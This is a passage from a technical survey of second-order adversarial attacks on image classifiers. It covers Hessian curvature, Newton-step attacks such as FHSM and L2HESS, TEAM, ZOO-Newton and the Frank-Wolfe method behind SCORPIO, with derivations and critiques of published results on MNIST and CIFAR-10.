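Curvature is most useful to an attacker when it reveals directions that the gradient misses, as in the three-class example. On real networks, the directions of high curvature overlap considerably with the gradient. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the absolute cosine of the angle between the gradient and the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Over 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, it averaged 0.43 for the original network and 0.90 for the adversarially trained one, equivalent to angles of about 65 and 26 degrees.

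They compare these figures with about 0.02 for random directions in the full space of images, but the formula implies a higher baseline. In a ReLU network, the gradient and every curved direction lie in the space spanned by the differences between logit gradients, which has at most nine dimensions when there are ten classes. Two random directions in nine dimensions have an average absolute cosine of 0.27. By that standard, 0.43 is only modest alignment, though 0.90 is still strong. The comparison is rough because finite differences also detect kinks, which can add directions outside this space.

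Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured the curvature of the class boundary instead of the loss. They found that the boundary near CIFAR-10 images is almost flat in most directions, and that the few curved directions are largely the same for different images. They collected 200 of these curved directions from 100 training images. DeepFool uses only gradients, but for the two networks they studied, its perturbations had 64% and 60% of their length in the space spanned by those directions, compared with 25% for random noise.

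Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found that FGSM perturbations and universal perturbations, which fool a network on many images, also lie largely in the curved directions. The same directions account for most of the networks' accuracy on ordinary images, so a defence can't simply discard them. They then replaced the curvature calculation with a singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, and applied it to a collection of DeepFool perturbations. The resulting directions were related to accuracy in the same way.

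Jetley and colleagues acknowledge that the curvature of a ReLU network's boundary is strictly zero or undefined everywhere. Their finite differences, like those in the earlier boundary studies, effectively measure a smoothed version of the kinks.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) avoided that difficulty in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* by training ResNet-50 networks with ELU units, which curve smoothly for negative inputs. They used exact second derivatives to measure curvature at up to ten boundary points near each of 50 CIFAR-10 images. Every point had both positive and negative curvature, so the one-sided result for ReLU losses doesn't apply to the boundaries of smooth networks. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, and the curvature was greater in directions found by an attack than in random ones. A smaller test on a much larger network, a WideResNet-70,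 gave similar results, and the training method affected curvature more than the architecture did.

There is less evidence for transformers. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) studies input curvature in a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, trained on a small subset of ImageNet. It examines whether explanations of a network's output stay stable when the image changes slightly, and finds that penalizing curvature explicitly takes substantially more computation than reducing it through the choice of learning rates. An attacker could use the same cosine measurement to check separately whether a transformer's gradient lies as close to its most curved directions as a ResNet's does.

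## Taking a Newton step, and why it can point the wrong way

Within one linear region of a ReLU network, the cross-entropy loss is convex in the input. When every eigenvalue of the Hessian $H$ is positive, the Newton step $-H^{-1}g$ leads to the minimum of the quadratic model, so it lowers the loss that an untargeted attack is supposed to raise. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) concludes that Newton's method is suited only to minimizing convex functions. An untargeted attack tries to maximize a locally convex function instead.

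The usual fix is to flip the sign and step along $H^{-1}g$. For example, *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) sets the derivative of the quadratic model to zero, which gives $-H^{-1}g$, but writes the step without the minus sign. The flipped step does climb when all the eigenvalues of $H$ are positive, because $g^\top H^{-1} g$ is then positive. But it points directly away from the model's minimum, which is not necessarily toward the highest point within the perturbation limit.

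The sign problem arises only when maximizing an objective. Targeted attacks, including the 2013 L-BFGS attack, minimize theirs, so $-H^{-1}g$ has the right sign for them. On networks with smooth activations, the Hessian can have eigenvalues of both signs, so neither $-H^{-1}g$ nor the flipped step $H^{-1}g$ is guaranteed to point uphill. The flipped step goes downhill along every direction of negative curvature in which the gradient has a component.

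### Dividing by the curvature

Even with the right sign, the step has the wrong proportions. Take two pixel values with

$$g = (1, 1), \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and an L2 limit of 0.5. The table shows how much the quadratic model changes for steps of that length.

| Direction | Step | Gradient term | Curvature term | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton, $-H^{-1}g$ | (−0.03, −0.50) | −0.53 | 0.07 | −0.46 |
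| Flipped Newton, $H^{-1}g$ | (0.03, 0.50) | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Gradient, $g$ | (0.35, 0.35) | 0.71 | 0.53 | 1.24 |
| First pixel only | (0.50, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Best point within the limit | (0.49, 0.10) | 0.59 | 0.96 | 1.55 |

The flipped Newton step gains less than half as much as the gradient step. It puts almost the whole budget into the second pixel, while the best step puts almost all of it into the first.

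Dividing by the curvature makes sense for a minimizer. Along a strongly curved axis the slope soon drops to zero, so the minimum is only 0.125 away for the first pixel, compared with 2 for the second. Uphill, the slope keeps growing, so there is no such point to overshoot. It grows fastest where the curvature is largest, which is where the flipped step moves least.

More generally, under an L2 limit, the flipped Newton step never increases the loss more than a gradient step of the same length on a quadratic model without negative curvature. The gradient step has the largest possible gradient term by definition. The curvature term is $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2$ times a weighted average of the eigenvalues. If $\gamma_i$ is the gradient's component along eigenvector $i$ and $\nu_i$ is the eigenvalue, the weights are proportional to $\gamma_i^2$ for the gradient step and $\gamma_i^2/\nu_i^2$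 for the flipped step. The flipped step's weights favour small eigenvalues, so its average cannot be higher. The two steps tie only if the gradient lies entirely in directions with the same curvature.

Under an L-infinity limit, the attack uses only the signs of the step. A diagonal Hessian with positive entries changes none of them, so in the example above $\mathrm{sign}(H^{-1}g)$ is the same as $\mathrm{sign}(g)$. Only interactions between pixels can make a difference. Suppose instead that

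$$g = (1, 0.5), \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1}g \approx (0.36, -0.14).$$

The second pixel now moves against its own gradient. With a limit of 0.1, the quadratic model rises by 0.22 when the step uses the gradient's signs and by 0.06 when it uses the flipped Newton signs.

### What the flipped step does to the logits

A further obstacle is that a ReLU network's input Hessian usually has no inverse. On CIFAR-10, at most nine of its 3,072 eigenvalues are nonzero. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) states that Newton's method cannot work when the Hessian is singular. The standard substitute for the inverse is the pseudo-inverse $H^+$, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the others at zero.

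With cross-entropy loss, the step $H^+g$ has a simple effect on the logits, which is derived below from the Hessian formula and is not a published finding. The derivation assumes that the logit gradients are linearly independent and that the logits stay linear along the step.

Let $y$ be the true class and let $A = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, so that $H = J^\top A J$ and $g = J^\top(p - e_y)$. Let $u = J\delta$ be the change in the logits caused by $\delta = H^+g$.

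1. The entries of $p - e_y$ sum to zero, and $A$ can produce any vector whose entries sum to zero. The gradient therefore lies in the range of $H$, and $\delta$ solves $H\delta = g$ exactly.
2. Substituting the two formulas gives $J^\top(Au - p + e_y) = 0$. Since the logit gradients are independent, $Au = p - e_y$.
3. One solution is $u = -e_y/p_y$, because $\mathrm{diag}(p)u = -e_y$ and $p^\top u = -1$. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves $Au$ unchanged, and there are no other solutions.

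So the change in the logits is

$$u = -\frac{e_y}{p_y} + \text{a constant}.$$

The flipped step raises every wrong class by $1/p_y$ relative to the true one, regardless of how likely that wrong class is or how hard its logit is to move. An attack needs only one wrong class to win, so raising the others is wasted effort. The unflipped Newton step instead raises the true class by $1/p_y$ relative to every wrong one. If $p_y$ is 0.8, a full step increases it to 0.93.

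In the earlier three-class example, the flipped step loses the gradient's largest component when one rival is more likely than the other. The logit gradients are still $(0, 0, 10)$ for the correct class and $(10, 30, 10)$ and $(10, -30, 10)$ for the rivals, but the probabilities are now 0.8, 0.19 and 0.01, respectively. The gradient becomes $(2, 5.4, 0)$, while the flipped step is $H^+g = (0.125, 0, 0)$.

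| Direction | Rise in loss over a step of 0.05 | Distance to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped Newton, $H^+g$ | 0.12 | 0.144 |
| Gradient | 0.55 | 0.045 |
| Likelier rival's logit minus the correct logit | 0.55 | 0.045 |

Changing the second pixel raises one rival and lowers the other, so the only way to raise both equally is to leave that pixel unchanged. The flipped step therefore doesn't use the pixel with the largest derivative, and has to go more than three times as far.

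On a real network, how much farther the flipped step must go than a step aimed at the nearest rival class depends on the logit gradients. If they are all perpendicular and equally long, it must go 34% farther with ten classes, and never more than 41% farther with any number of classes. When the rivals' gradients conflict, as they do here, the extra distance can be much larger.

For a targeted attack, the same algebra shows that the ordinary Newton step raises the target class's logit by $1/p_t$ relative to every other class's. The step points the right way but can be much too long. If the target's probability is 0.001, the step would raise its logit by 1,000 relative to the others, far outside the region where the quadratic model is accurate.

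### The test on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Yao and colleagues tried two attacks based on the flipped step. They call the L-infinity version FHSM and the L2 version L2HESS:

$$\delta_{\mathrm{FHSM}} = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(H^{-1}g), \qquad \delta_{\mathrm{L2HESS}} = \varepsilon\,\frac{H^{-1}g}{\|H^{-1}g\|_2}.$$

Yao and colleagues replaced $g$ with $H^{-1}g$ in FGSM and the L2 gradient attack. They found $H^{-1}g$ using conjugate gradients, an iterative method for solving $Hv = g$ that needs only products of the Hessian with vectors. They limited perturbations to 0.1 (L-infinity) and 2.8 (L2) on MNIST, and to 0.02 (L-infinity) and 1.2 (L2) on CIFAR-10.

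They attacked an ordinary network on each test set, then continued training it on the images from each attack in turn. The tables give the percent accuracy of all six resulting networks. According to the captions, all the adversarial images came from attacks on the original network, so only the first row of each table measures a direct attack, and the other rows measure how well the images transfer to a retrained network.

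| MNIST network | Unmodified images | FGSM | 10-step FGSM | L2 gradient | FHSM | L2HESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.32 | 60.37 | 77.27 | 14.32 | 82.04 | 33.21 |
| Trained on FGSM | 99.49 | 96.18 | 97.44 | 63.46 | 97.56 | 83.33 |
| Trained on 10-step FGSM | 99.50 | 96.52 | 97.63 | 66.15 | 97.66 | 84.64 |
| Trained on L2 gradient | 98.91 | 96.88 | 97.39 | 86.23 | 97.66 | 92.56 |
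| Trained on FHSM | 99.45 | 94.41 | 96.48 | 52.67 | 96.89 | 77.58 |
| Trained on L2HESS | 98.72 | 95.02 | 96.49 | 77.18 | 97.43 | 90.33 |

| CIFAR-10 network | Unmodified images | FGSM | 10-step FGSM | L2 gradient | FHSM | L2HESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.46 | 15.25 | 4.46 | 12.37 | 29.64 | 22.93 |
| Trained on FGSM | 71.82 | 63.05 | 63.44 | 57.68 | 66.04 | 62.36 |
| Trained on 10-step FGSM | 71.14 | 63.32 | 63.88 | 58.25 | 65.95 | 62.70 |
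| Trained on L2 gradient | 63.52 | 59.33 | 59.73 | 57.35 | 60.44 | 58.98 |
| Trained on FHSM | 74.34 | 47.65 | 43.95 | 38.45 | 62.75 | 55.77 |
| Trained on L2HESS | 71.59 | 50.05 | 46.66 | 42.95 | 62.87 | 58.42 |

In every row of both tables, FHSM was weaker than FGSM and L2HESS was weaker than the L2 gradient attack. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, FHSM left accuracy at 29.64%, compared with 15.25% for FGSM, which needs a single gradient, and 4.46% for 10-step FGSM. Yao and colleagues write that the second-order attacks look good on MNIST, but these attacks were weaker than the gradient attacks there too. The MNIST results need some caution because 10-step FGSM was weaker than one-step FGSM, which should not happen and may be due to a poor step size.

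The Hessian-based images were also worse training data on CIFAR-10. The two networks trained on them scored 49.71% and 52.19% on average over the five attacks, compared with 59.16% to 62.82% for the three trained on images from gradient attacks.

Yao and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that the Hessian's low rank, at most ten, causes numerical trouble for the conjugate gradient solver. That is plausible, but low rank alone need not make the solver fail. The gradient lies entirely in the curved directions, so in exact arithmetic the solver would stay within them and reach $H^+g$ within nine iterations. Even this exact solution would favour the flattest of those directions. The first iterate of conjugate gradients, started from zero, is a multiple of the gradient, so stopping the solver early might even have made the attack stronger.

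Their other explanation is that an attack should move the image towards the decision boundary, not just maximize the loss. This fits the logit derivation, in which the flipped step is spread over all the wrong classes. But FGSM also uses the same loss without accounting for the boundary, so this can't explain why FHSM does worse than FGSM. Dividing by the curvature can explain it, because it makes the step less effective at raising the loss.

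An experiment that needs little compute could distinguish the numerical explanation from the geometric one. On a ten-class ReLU network, ten backward passes give all the logit gradients, and solving a small linear system then gives $H^+g$ without an iterative solver. If this exact step were as weak as FHSM, computing the step more accurately would not have made the attack stronger.

### What a damping term repairs

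The standard remedy for a singular Hessian is to add a positive number $\mu$ to every eigenvalue, which changes the flipped step to

$$\delta = (H + \mu I)^{-1} g.$$

If $H$ has no negative eigenvalues, adding $\mu I$ to it makes the matrix invertible and limits the damage from rounding, because no component of the gradient gets multiplied by more than $1/\mu$. If the network is smooth and some eigenvalues are negative, a $\mu$ larger than the absolute value of the most negative one ensures that the step points uphill.

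Damping does not repair the proportions. Each component of the gradient is now divided by $\nu_i + \mu$, so the most curved directions still shrink the most. In the two-pixel example with an L2 limit of 0.5, the quadratic model rises as follows:

| Damping $\mu$ | Rise in the quadratic model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1.20 |
| Gradient step | 1.24 |

More damping helps only because it brings the step closer to a gradient step. Damping is more useful for attacks that minimize a loss, such as targeted attacks, because it also shortens the very large steps that occur when the target's probability is small.

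### Using the Hessian without inverting it

The one-step spectral attack in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2018) weights directions the opposite way from a Newton step. It moves the image along the eigenvector of the Fisher information matrix with the largest eigenvalue. This matrix measures how quickly the predicted probabilities change with the input, and within a linear piece of a ReLU network it equals the Hessian of the cross-entropy. The attack therefore moves the image only along the direction that $H^{-1}$ shrinks most. Zhao and colleagues report better results than the methods they compared it with. In the two-pixel example, the attack changes only the first pixel and gains 1.50 of a possible 1.55.

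*SmoothHess* (2023) also reports a benefit from second derivatives on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Attacks that used both the gradient and the Hessian of the predicted probability were generally stronger than attacks that used the gradient alone, so FHSM's poor results don't show that the Hessian is useless. But SmoothGrad, a first-order method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was stronger than the combination in every setting except MNIST at a limit of 0.25. This is perhaps because averaging over a neighbourhood takes in kinks that the exact Hessian at a single point misses.

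### TEAM: a quadratic model of one class

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TEAM*, avoid the sign problem by keeping the perturbation limit inside the optimization. They take the network's output $f$ for the true class, either its logit or its probability, and minimize its second-order expansion:

$$\min_\delta \; f(x) + \nabla f(x)^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top \nabla^2 f(x)\,\delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le C.$$

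They solve this with a Lagrange multiplier and raise $C$ in small steps until the label changes. A targeted version maximizes the target's output instead. The expansion stays centred on the original image, so it becomes less accurate as $C$ grows.

Their networks were small and had a layer of sigmoid units just before the output, which gives the logits some curvature. In a pure ReLU network, the Hessian of a logit is zero almost everywhere, so the attack on the true class's logit would reduce to a gradient step.

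TEAM has two versions with different experiments, and their untargeted results are hard to reconcile. The table shows the average L2 distance of successful attacks, with success rates in brackets. M-DI²-FGSM is iterated FGSM with momentum and random resizing of the image.

| Attack | MNIST, first version | MNIST, later version | CIFAR-10, first version | CIFAR-10, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
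| TEAM, true-class logit | 0.91 (100%) | 0.91 (100%) | 0.29 (100%) | 0.29 (100%) |
| DeepFool | 1.66 (88.1%) | 2.21 (100%) | 0.16 (81.4%) | 0.90 (99.6%) |
| M-DI²-FGSM | 3.14 (56.6%) | 3.14 (100%) | 1.85 (48.1%) | 1.85 (99.4%) |
| PGD | 5.17 (100%) | not tested | 1.63 (86.5%) | not tested |

Between the versions, the number of test images fell from 500 to 300, and the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 82%. But TEAM's distances stayed the same to two decimal places, while DeepFool's changed by a factor of more than five on CIFAR-10. The PGD L2 distance of 5.17 for MNIST is also impossible as described. The first version of *TEAM* gives a limit of 8 brightness levels per pixel, which allows an L2 distance of at most 0.88 on a 784-pixel image.

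In the later version's targeted tests with random target labels, TEAM's average L2 distance was 1.84 on MNIST and 0.70 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.21 and 0.75 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. TEAM succeeded on every image, while the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 96.2% of MNIST images and 99.2% of CIFAR-10 images. But Qian and colleagues fixed the Carlini-Wagner attack's constant at 1 instead of searching for the best value, which weakens the attack. They also report average L-infinity distances above 2 for TEAM, although a pixel value between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1.

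TEAM also fooled defensively distilled networks every time. But an attack on the logits bypasses the saturated softmax with or without second derivatives, so we can infer little about curvature from this success. Overall, TEAM is weak evidence for second-order attacks, though its formulation is sounder than the flipped Newton step.

To save computation, TEAM also has a Gauss-Newton variant. It minimizes $\tfrac{1}{2}f^2$ and replaces the Hessian with the product of the gradient with itself, plus a shift:

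$$\delta = -\alpha\left(\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top + \mu I\right)^{-1}\nabla f\, f = -\frac{\alpha f}{\|\nabla f\|_2^2 + \mu}\,\nabla f.$$

The right-hand side is a gradient step with a particular length. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\mu = 0$ it is DeepFool's formula, so the variant contains no second-order information about the network. The published $\mu$ is minus the smallest eigenvalue of $\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top$, which is zero for any image with more than one pixel, so the matrix stays singular.

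The later version has its own sign problem because it applies this formula to the target class. Minimizing the square of the target's probability drives that probability towards zero, but the attack needs to raise it. The first version correctly uses the true class. Both versions describe the variant as less precise than the full method, and use it only to turn blank images into "digits", without reporting any distances.

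### ZOO-Newton: one second derivative per pixel

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, attack networks whose internals are hidden, using only the output probabilities. They estimate derivatives by changing one pixel value at a time by a small amount $h$:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x + he_i) - f(x - he_i)}{2h}, \qquad \hat h_i = \frac{f(x + he_i) - 2f(x) + f(x - he_i)}{h^2}.$$

Here $f$ is the Carlini-Wagner objective with log-probabilities in place of logits. Computing all 3,072 first derivatives of $f$ for a CIFAR-10 image takes 6,144 evaluations of the network, and getting the second derivative for every pixel value as well takes only one more evaluation. These second derivatives are only the diagonal entries of the Hessian, so they leave out all interactions between pixels.

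Each iteration updates 128 randomly chosen values. ZOO-Newton moves each by $-\eta\,\hat g_i/\hat h_i$ if the estimated curvature is positive, and by $-\eta\,\hat g_i$ otherwise. The attack minimizes, so the sign is right. ZOO-Adam uses only the first derivatives, with the Adam optimizer. Chen and colleagues compared them on the same networks:

| Test | Success, Adam | Success, Newton | L2 distance, Adam | L2 distance, Newton | Minutes, Adam | Minutes, Newton |
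|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 100% | 100% | 1.496 | 1.515 | 1.38 | 2.75 |
| MNIST, targeted | 98.9% | 98.9% | 1.987 | 2.057 | 1.62 | 2.06 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.236 | 3.43 | 4.41 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 96.8% | 97.0% | 0.399 | 0.542 | 3.95 | 4.40 |

ZOO-Newton was slower in all four tests, and its perturbations were 1% to 4% larger on MNIST and 18% to 36% larger on CIFAR-10. The success rates were practically the same.

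The reason may be that there was hardly any curvature to estimate. Chen and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's ReLU networks, whose logits are piecewise linear in the input, and the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. Within a linear piece, the only second derivative therefore comes from the squared distance, and it is 2 for every pixel. On MNIST, where the attack clips pixel values instead of changing variables, ZOO-Newton with exact derivatives would be gradient descent with half the step size.

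The estimates were probably also inaccurate. With $h = 0.0001$, a single rounding error of $6 \times 10^{-8}$, typical of single precision for a loss near 1, changes $\hat g_i$ by only 0.0003 but $\hat h_i$ by 6, three times the true value. If the loss has a kink at the pixel's current value and its slope changes there by 0.1, $\hat h_i$ is off by 1,000. A large positive error makes the step tiny, and a negative estimate switches the update to plain gradient descent. ZOO-Newton's step lengths may therefore have been largely noise. If so, the comparison shows that Adam works better than Newton steps when the derivatives are noisy, but not that it would do so if the curvature were accurate.

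## Maximizing a quadratic model inside the perturbation limit

Instead of taking a Newton step, an untargeted attack can look for the highest point of the quadratic model within the perturbation limit. TEAM optimizes a single class's output in this way, and an attack can do the same with the whole loss:

$$\max_v \; Q(v) = g^\top v + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v^\top H v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v\| \le \varepsilon.$$

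Attacks can maximize the quadratic model exactly under an L2 limit with fairly little computation. Finding the exact maximum under an L-infinity limit is impractical, so attacks take approximate steps.

### The exact step under an L2 limit

If the best point lies on the edge of the L2 ball, the model's gradient there must point straight outwards, because otherwise a move along the edge would raise the model further. The model's gradient at $v$ is $g + Hv$ and the outward direction is $v$ itself, so for some number $\lambda \ge 0$

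$$g + Hv = \lambda v, \qquad v = (\lambda I - H)^{-1} g.$$

Several values of $\lambda$ can give a step of length $\varepsilon$. The right one is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue of $H$. To check this, substitute $(\lambda I - H)v$ for $g$ and compare $v$ with any other allowed step $w$:

$$Q(v) - Q(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(w-v)^\top(\lambda I - H)(w-v) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left(\varepsilon^2 - \|w\|_2^2\right).$$

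With such a $\lambda$, neither term can be negative, so no allowed step gives the model a higher value. If every eigenvalue of $H$ is negative, the model may peak inside the ball, in which case $\lambda = 0$ and the formula gives the ordinary Newton step.

Let $\gamma_i$ again be the gradient's component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\nu_i$. The exact step's component along that eigenvector is $\gamma_i/(\lambda - \nu_i)$, compared with $\gamma_i/\nu_i$ for the flipped Newton step $H^{-1}g$. The exact step therefore moves further along the most curved directions, which the flipped step shrinks. In the earlier two-pixel example, $\lambda$ is about 10.05, and the formula gives the step listed as best in that example's table.

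The length of $v$ falls steadily as $\lambda$ rises, so bisection can find the $\lambda$ that gives $v$ length $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is very small, $\lambda$ is close to $\|g\|_2/\varepsilon$ and the step is almost the gradient step. As $\varepsilon$ grows, $\lambda$ approaches the largest eigenvalue and the step usually turns towards the corresponding eigenvector, which is the direction the one-step spectral attack uses.

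The formula fails when the gradient has no component along the top eigenvector and even the smallest permitted $\lambda$ gives too short a step. This happens in the three-class example with two equally likely rivals, where $g = (2, 0, 0)$ and the eigenvalues are 16, 180 and 0. At $\lambda = 180$, the first component is $2/164 = 0.012$, but the limit is 0.05. Moving along the top eigenvector, in either direction, until the step reaches the limit gives the solution $(0.012, \pm 0.048, 0)$. This raises the model about twice as much as a gradient step does. An exact tie is unlikely on a real image, but a near tie puts $\lambda$ very close to the largest eigenvalue, so the search for $\lambda$ needs care.

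For a ReLU network with cross-entropy loss, the best step lies in the small subspace that contains the gradient and the directions in which the loss curves. On CIFAR-10, ten backward passes therefore reduce the problem to nine variables. The formula for the step ignores the pixel range, so the attack still has to clip the result.

The exact step often differs little from the gradient step. Suppose that the logit gradients are perpendicular and equally long, and that the wrong classes are equally likely. Then, by the Hessian formula, the gradient is an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is $Kp_y$ times as large as any other nonzero one. At 90% confidence, this ratio is 9 for ten classes and 900 for a thousand, and the best L2 step is exactly the gradient step. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* proves that the leading eigenvector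 is almost parallel to the gradient when the prediction is confident and there are many classes.

### Why an L-infinity limit is harder

If $H$ has no negative eigenvalues, $Q$ is convex and reaches its maximum over the box at a corner, where every pixel value has moved up or down by the full $\varepsilon$. A CIFAR-10 image has $2^{3072}$ corners, or about $10^{925}$. No known method avoids an exponential search in general, because the problem includes maximum cut, which is NP-hard. The Hessian's low rank rules out most corners, but up to about $4 \times 10^{23}$ candidates remain on CIFAR-10.

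An approximate method can stop at the wrong corner. Take $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and

$$g = (1, 0.1), \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & -8 \\ -8 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The FGSM corner $(0.1, 0.1)$ raises the model by 0.13, while $(0.1, -0.1)$ raises it by 0.27. An attack that follows the signs of the model's gradient stays at the FGSM corner if it starts there, because the gradient at that point is $(1.2, 0.3)$. If the attack starts instead from $(0.1, 0.01)$, the gradient scaled to fit the limit, the model's gradient is $(1.92, -0.6)$, and its signs lead to the better corner, $(0.1, -0.1)$.

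### The Frank-Wolfe procedure

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability*, use this kind of approximation for both norms. They developed it for SCORPIO, a training method that penalizes the rise in loss at the point the approximation finds. The solver is the Frank-Wolfe method, which repeatedly maximizes a linear approximation over the allowed set and moves part of the way to the result:

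1. Compute the gradient $g$ at the original image and start from $v = \varepsilon g/\|g\|$.
2. Compute the model's gradient, $g + Hv$.
3. Find the allowed step $s$ that would be best if that gradient were constant. This is the usual L2 or sign step, with the model's gradient in place of $g$.
4. Replace $v$ with $(1-\gamma)v + \gamma s$, where $\gamma = 2/(2+k)$ and $k$ counts iterations from zero.
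5. Return to step 2.

The first $\gamma$ is 1, so the first iteration discards the starting point. After three iterations, the result is a weighted average of the three steps $s$, with weights 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. If a pixel's sign is positive in the first two steps and negative in the third, the average leaves that pixel unchanged. When $H$ has no negative eigenvalues, setting $\gamma = 1$ in any given iteration would increase the model's value at least as much as a smaller $\gamma$. Averaging may still help if the model is inaccurate.

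The published pseudocode starts from the unscaled gradient, which can lie outside the perturbation limit, but the proof that $Q$ never decreases requires a starting point inside it. For other $L_p$ norms, step 3 raises the absolute value of each entry to a power printed as $p/q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The correct power is $q/p$, though the two are equal for L2.

### An error bound that can be tighter

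Tsiligkaridis and Roberts also bound the loss that an attack gives up by maximizing the model exactly instead of the true loss. Let $L_A$ be the highest true loss within the limit and $L_Q$ the true loss at the model's maximum. If the loss has three continuous derivatives, then

$$|L_A - L_Q| \le 2\varepsilon\|g\|_q + 2\varepsilon^2\|H\|_{p,q} + \frac{\varepsilon^3 M}{3},$$

where $M$ bounds the third derivatives and $\|H\|_{p,q}$ measures how much $H$ can stretch an allowed step.

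The first two terms are unnecessary. Write $v_A$ and $v_Q$ for the two maximizing steps and $R$ for the error of the quadratic model. Since $v_Q$ maximizes $Q$, we have $Q(v_A) \le Q(v_Q)$, and therefore

$$0 \le L_A - L_Q \le R(v_A) - R(v_Q) \le \frac{\varepsilon^3 M}{3}.$$

The gap is therefore zero for an exactly quadratic loss, as it should be, while the published bound stays positive. Neither version covers ReLU networks, whose gradients are discontinuous. Both also assume the exact maximum of the quadratic model, which three Frank-Wolfe iterations may not find.

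Tsiligkaridis and Roberts infer from the theorem that the gap should be smaller under L-infinity limits because $\varepsilon$ is smaller. But comparing the two values of $\varepsilon$ is not enough, because the norms in the bound change too. On CIFAR-10, a change within the L-infinity limit of 8/255 can have an L2 length of 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 limit of 0.5.

### Three model steps against ten PGD steps

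Tsiligkaridis and Roberts compared three Frank-Wolfe iterations with ten steps of PGD under L2 limits of various sizes, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The quadratic attack needs four gradients in its less computationally intensive form. It was slightly more successful than PGD on networks trained for robustness, but much less successful on ordinary ones.

They attribute the difference to the less regular loss of ordinary networks. The quadratic model stays centred on the original image, while PGD computes a new gradient at each point it reaches. On a network with little curvature, the gradient hardly changes within the limit, so both attacks take similar steps. On an ordinary network, the gradient can change repeatedly, and PGD can adjust to changes that a single quadratic does not capture. The advantage on robust networks was small enough that the choice of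 step size for PGD could explain it.

Networks trained with SCORPIO were almost as robust as adversarially trained ones. Against ten-step PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, SCORPIO with three iterations reached 50.5% robust accuracy, compared with 51.5% for adversarial training with ten-step PGD. The curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached only 23.0%, though they had reported 36.3% for a ResNet-18 at the same limit. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts may therefore not have tuned that baseline well.

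### How much of the method is second-order

To avoid computing $Hv$ exactly, Tsiligkaridis and Roberts estimate it from two gradients. With their cheaper formula, the model's gradient becomes

$$g + Hv \approx g + \frac{\nabla\ell(x+hv) - g}{h} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{h}\right)g + \frac{1}{h}\nabla\ell(x+hv).$$

If $h = 1$, the two copies of $g$ cancel, leaving exactly $\nabla\ell(x+v)$, the ordinary gradient at the perturbed image. The procedure then becomes a first-order attack on the true loss and no longer uses a Hessian or quadratic model.

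Tsiligkaridis and Roberts searched for $h$ between 0.5 and 1.5 when training their networks. With this formula, they chose values of 0.95 to 1.15 on CIFAR-10, and 1.25 and 1.5 on SVHN. The table shows how each value of $h$ affects the two gradients.

| $h$ | Weight on the original gradient | Weight on the gradient at $x + hv$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −99 | 100 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | 1.05 |
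| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.15 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

A small $h$ magnifies the difference between two nearby gradients, as an estimate of local curvature should. But with the values chosen for CIFAR-10, the estimate mostly reproduces an ordinary gradient near the edge of the allowed set. SCORPIO is therefore close to a first-order method with an unusual schedule, in which each iteration averages in a new full-length step from the original image.

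For an exactly quadratic loss, every value of $h$ gives the same result, so a value near 1 does no harm. On a real network, a value near 1 makes the result also depend on the kinks between $x$ and $x+hv$. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts chose large values partly because earlier work had found that very local curvature made training less effective.

A central difference, which uses gradients at $x + hv$ and $x - hv$, avoids the cancellation at $h = 1$. It takes more computation than the other formula but didn't improve training. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 49.2% with the central difference and 50.5% with the other formula. A direct test of the Hessian's contribution would keep the schedule fixed and compare the attack at $h = 1$ and at a small $h$.

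### Smoothing the network first

*SmoothHess* measures curvature over a neighbourhood in another way. It averages the network's output $f$ over Gaussian noise $\delta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ and takes the Hessian of the average. Averaging the network's own Hessians would not work for a logit, because they are zero almost everywhere. But the Hessian of the averaged function depends only on gradients:

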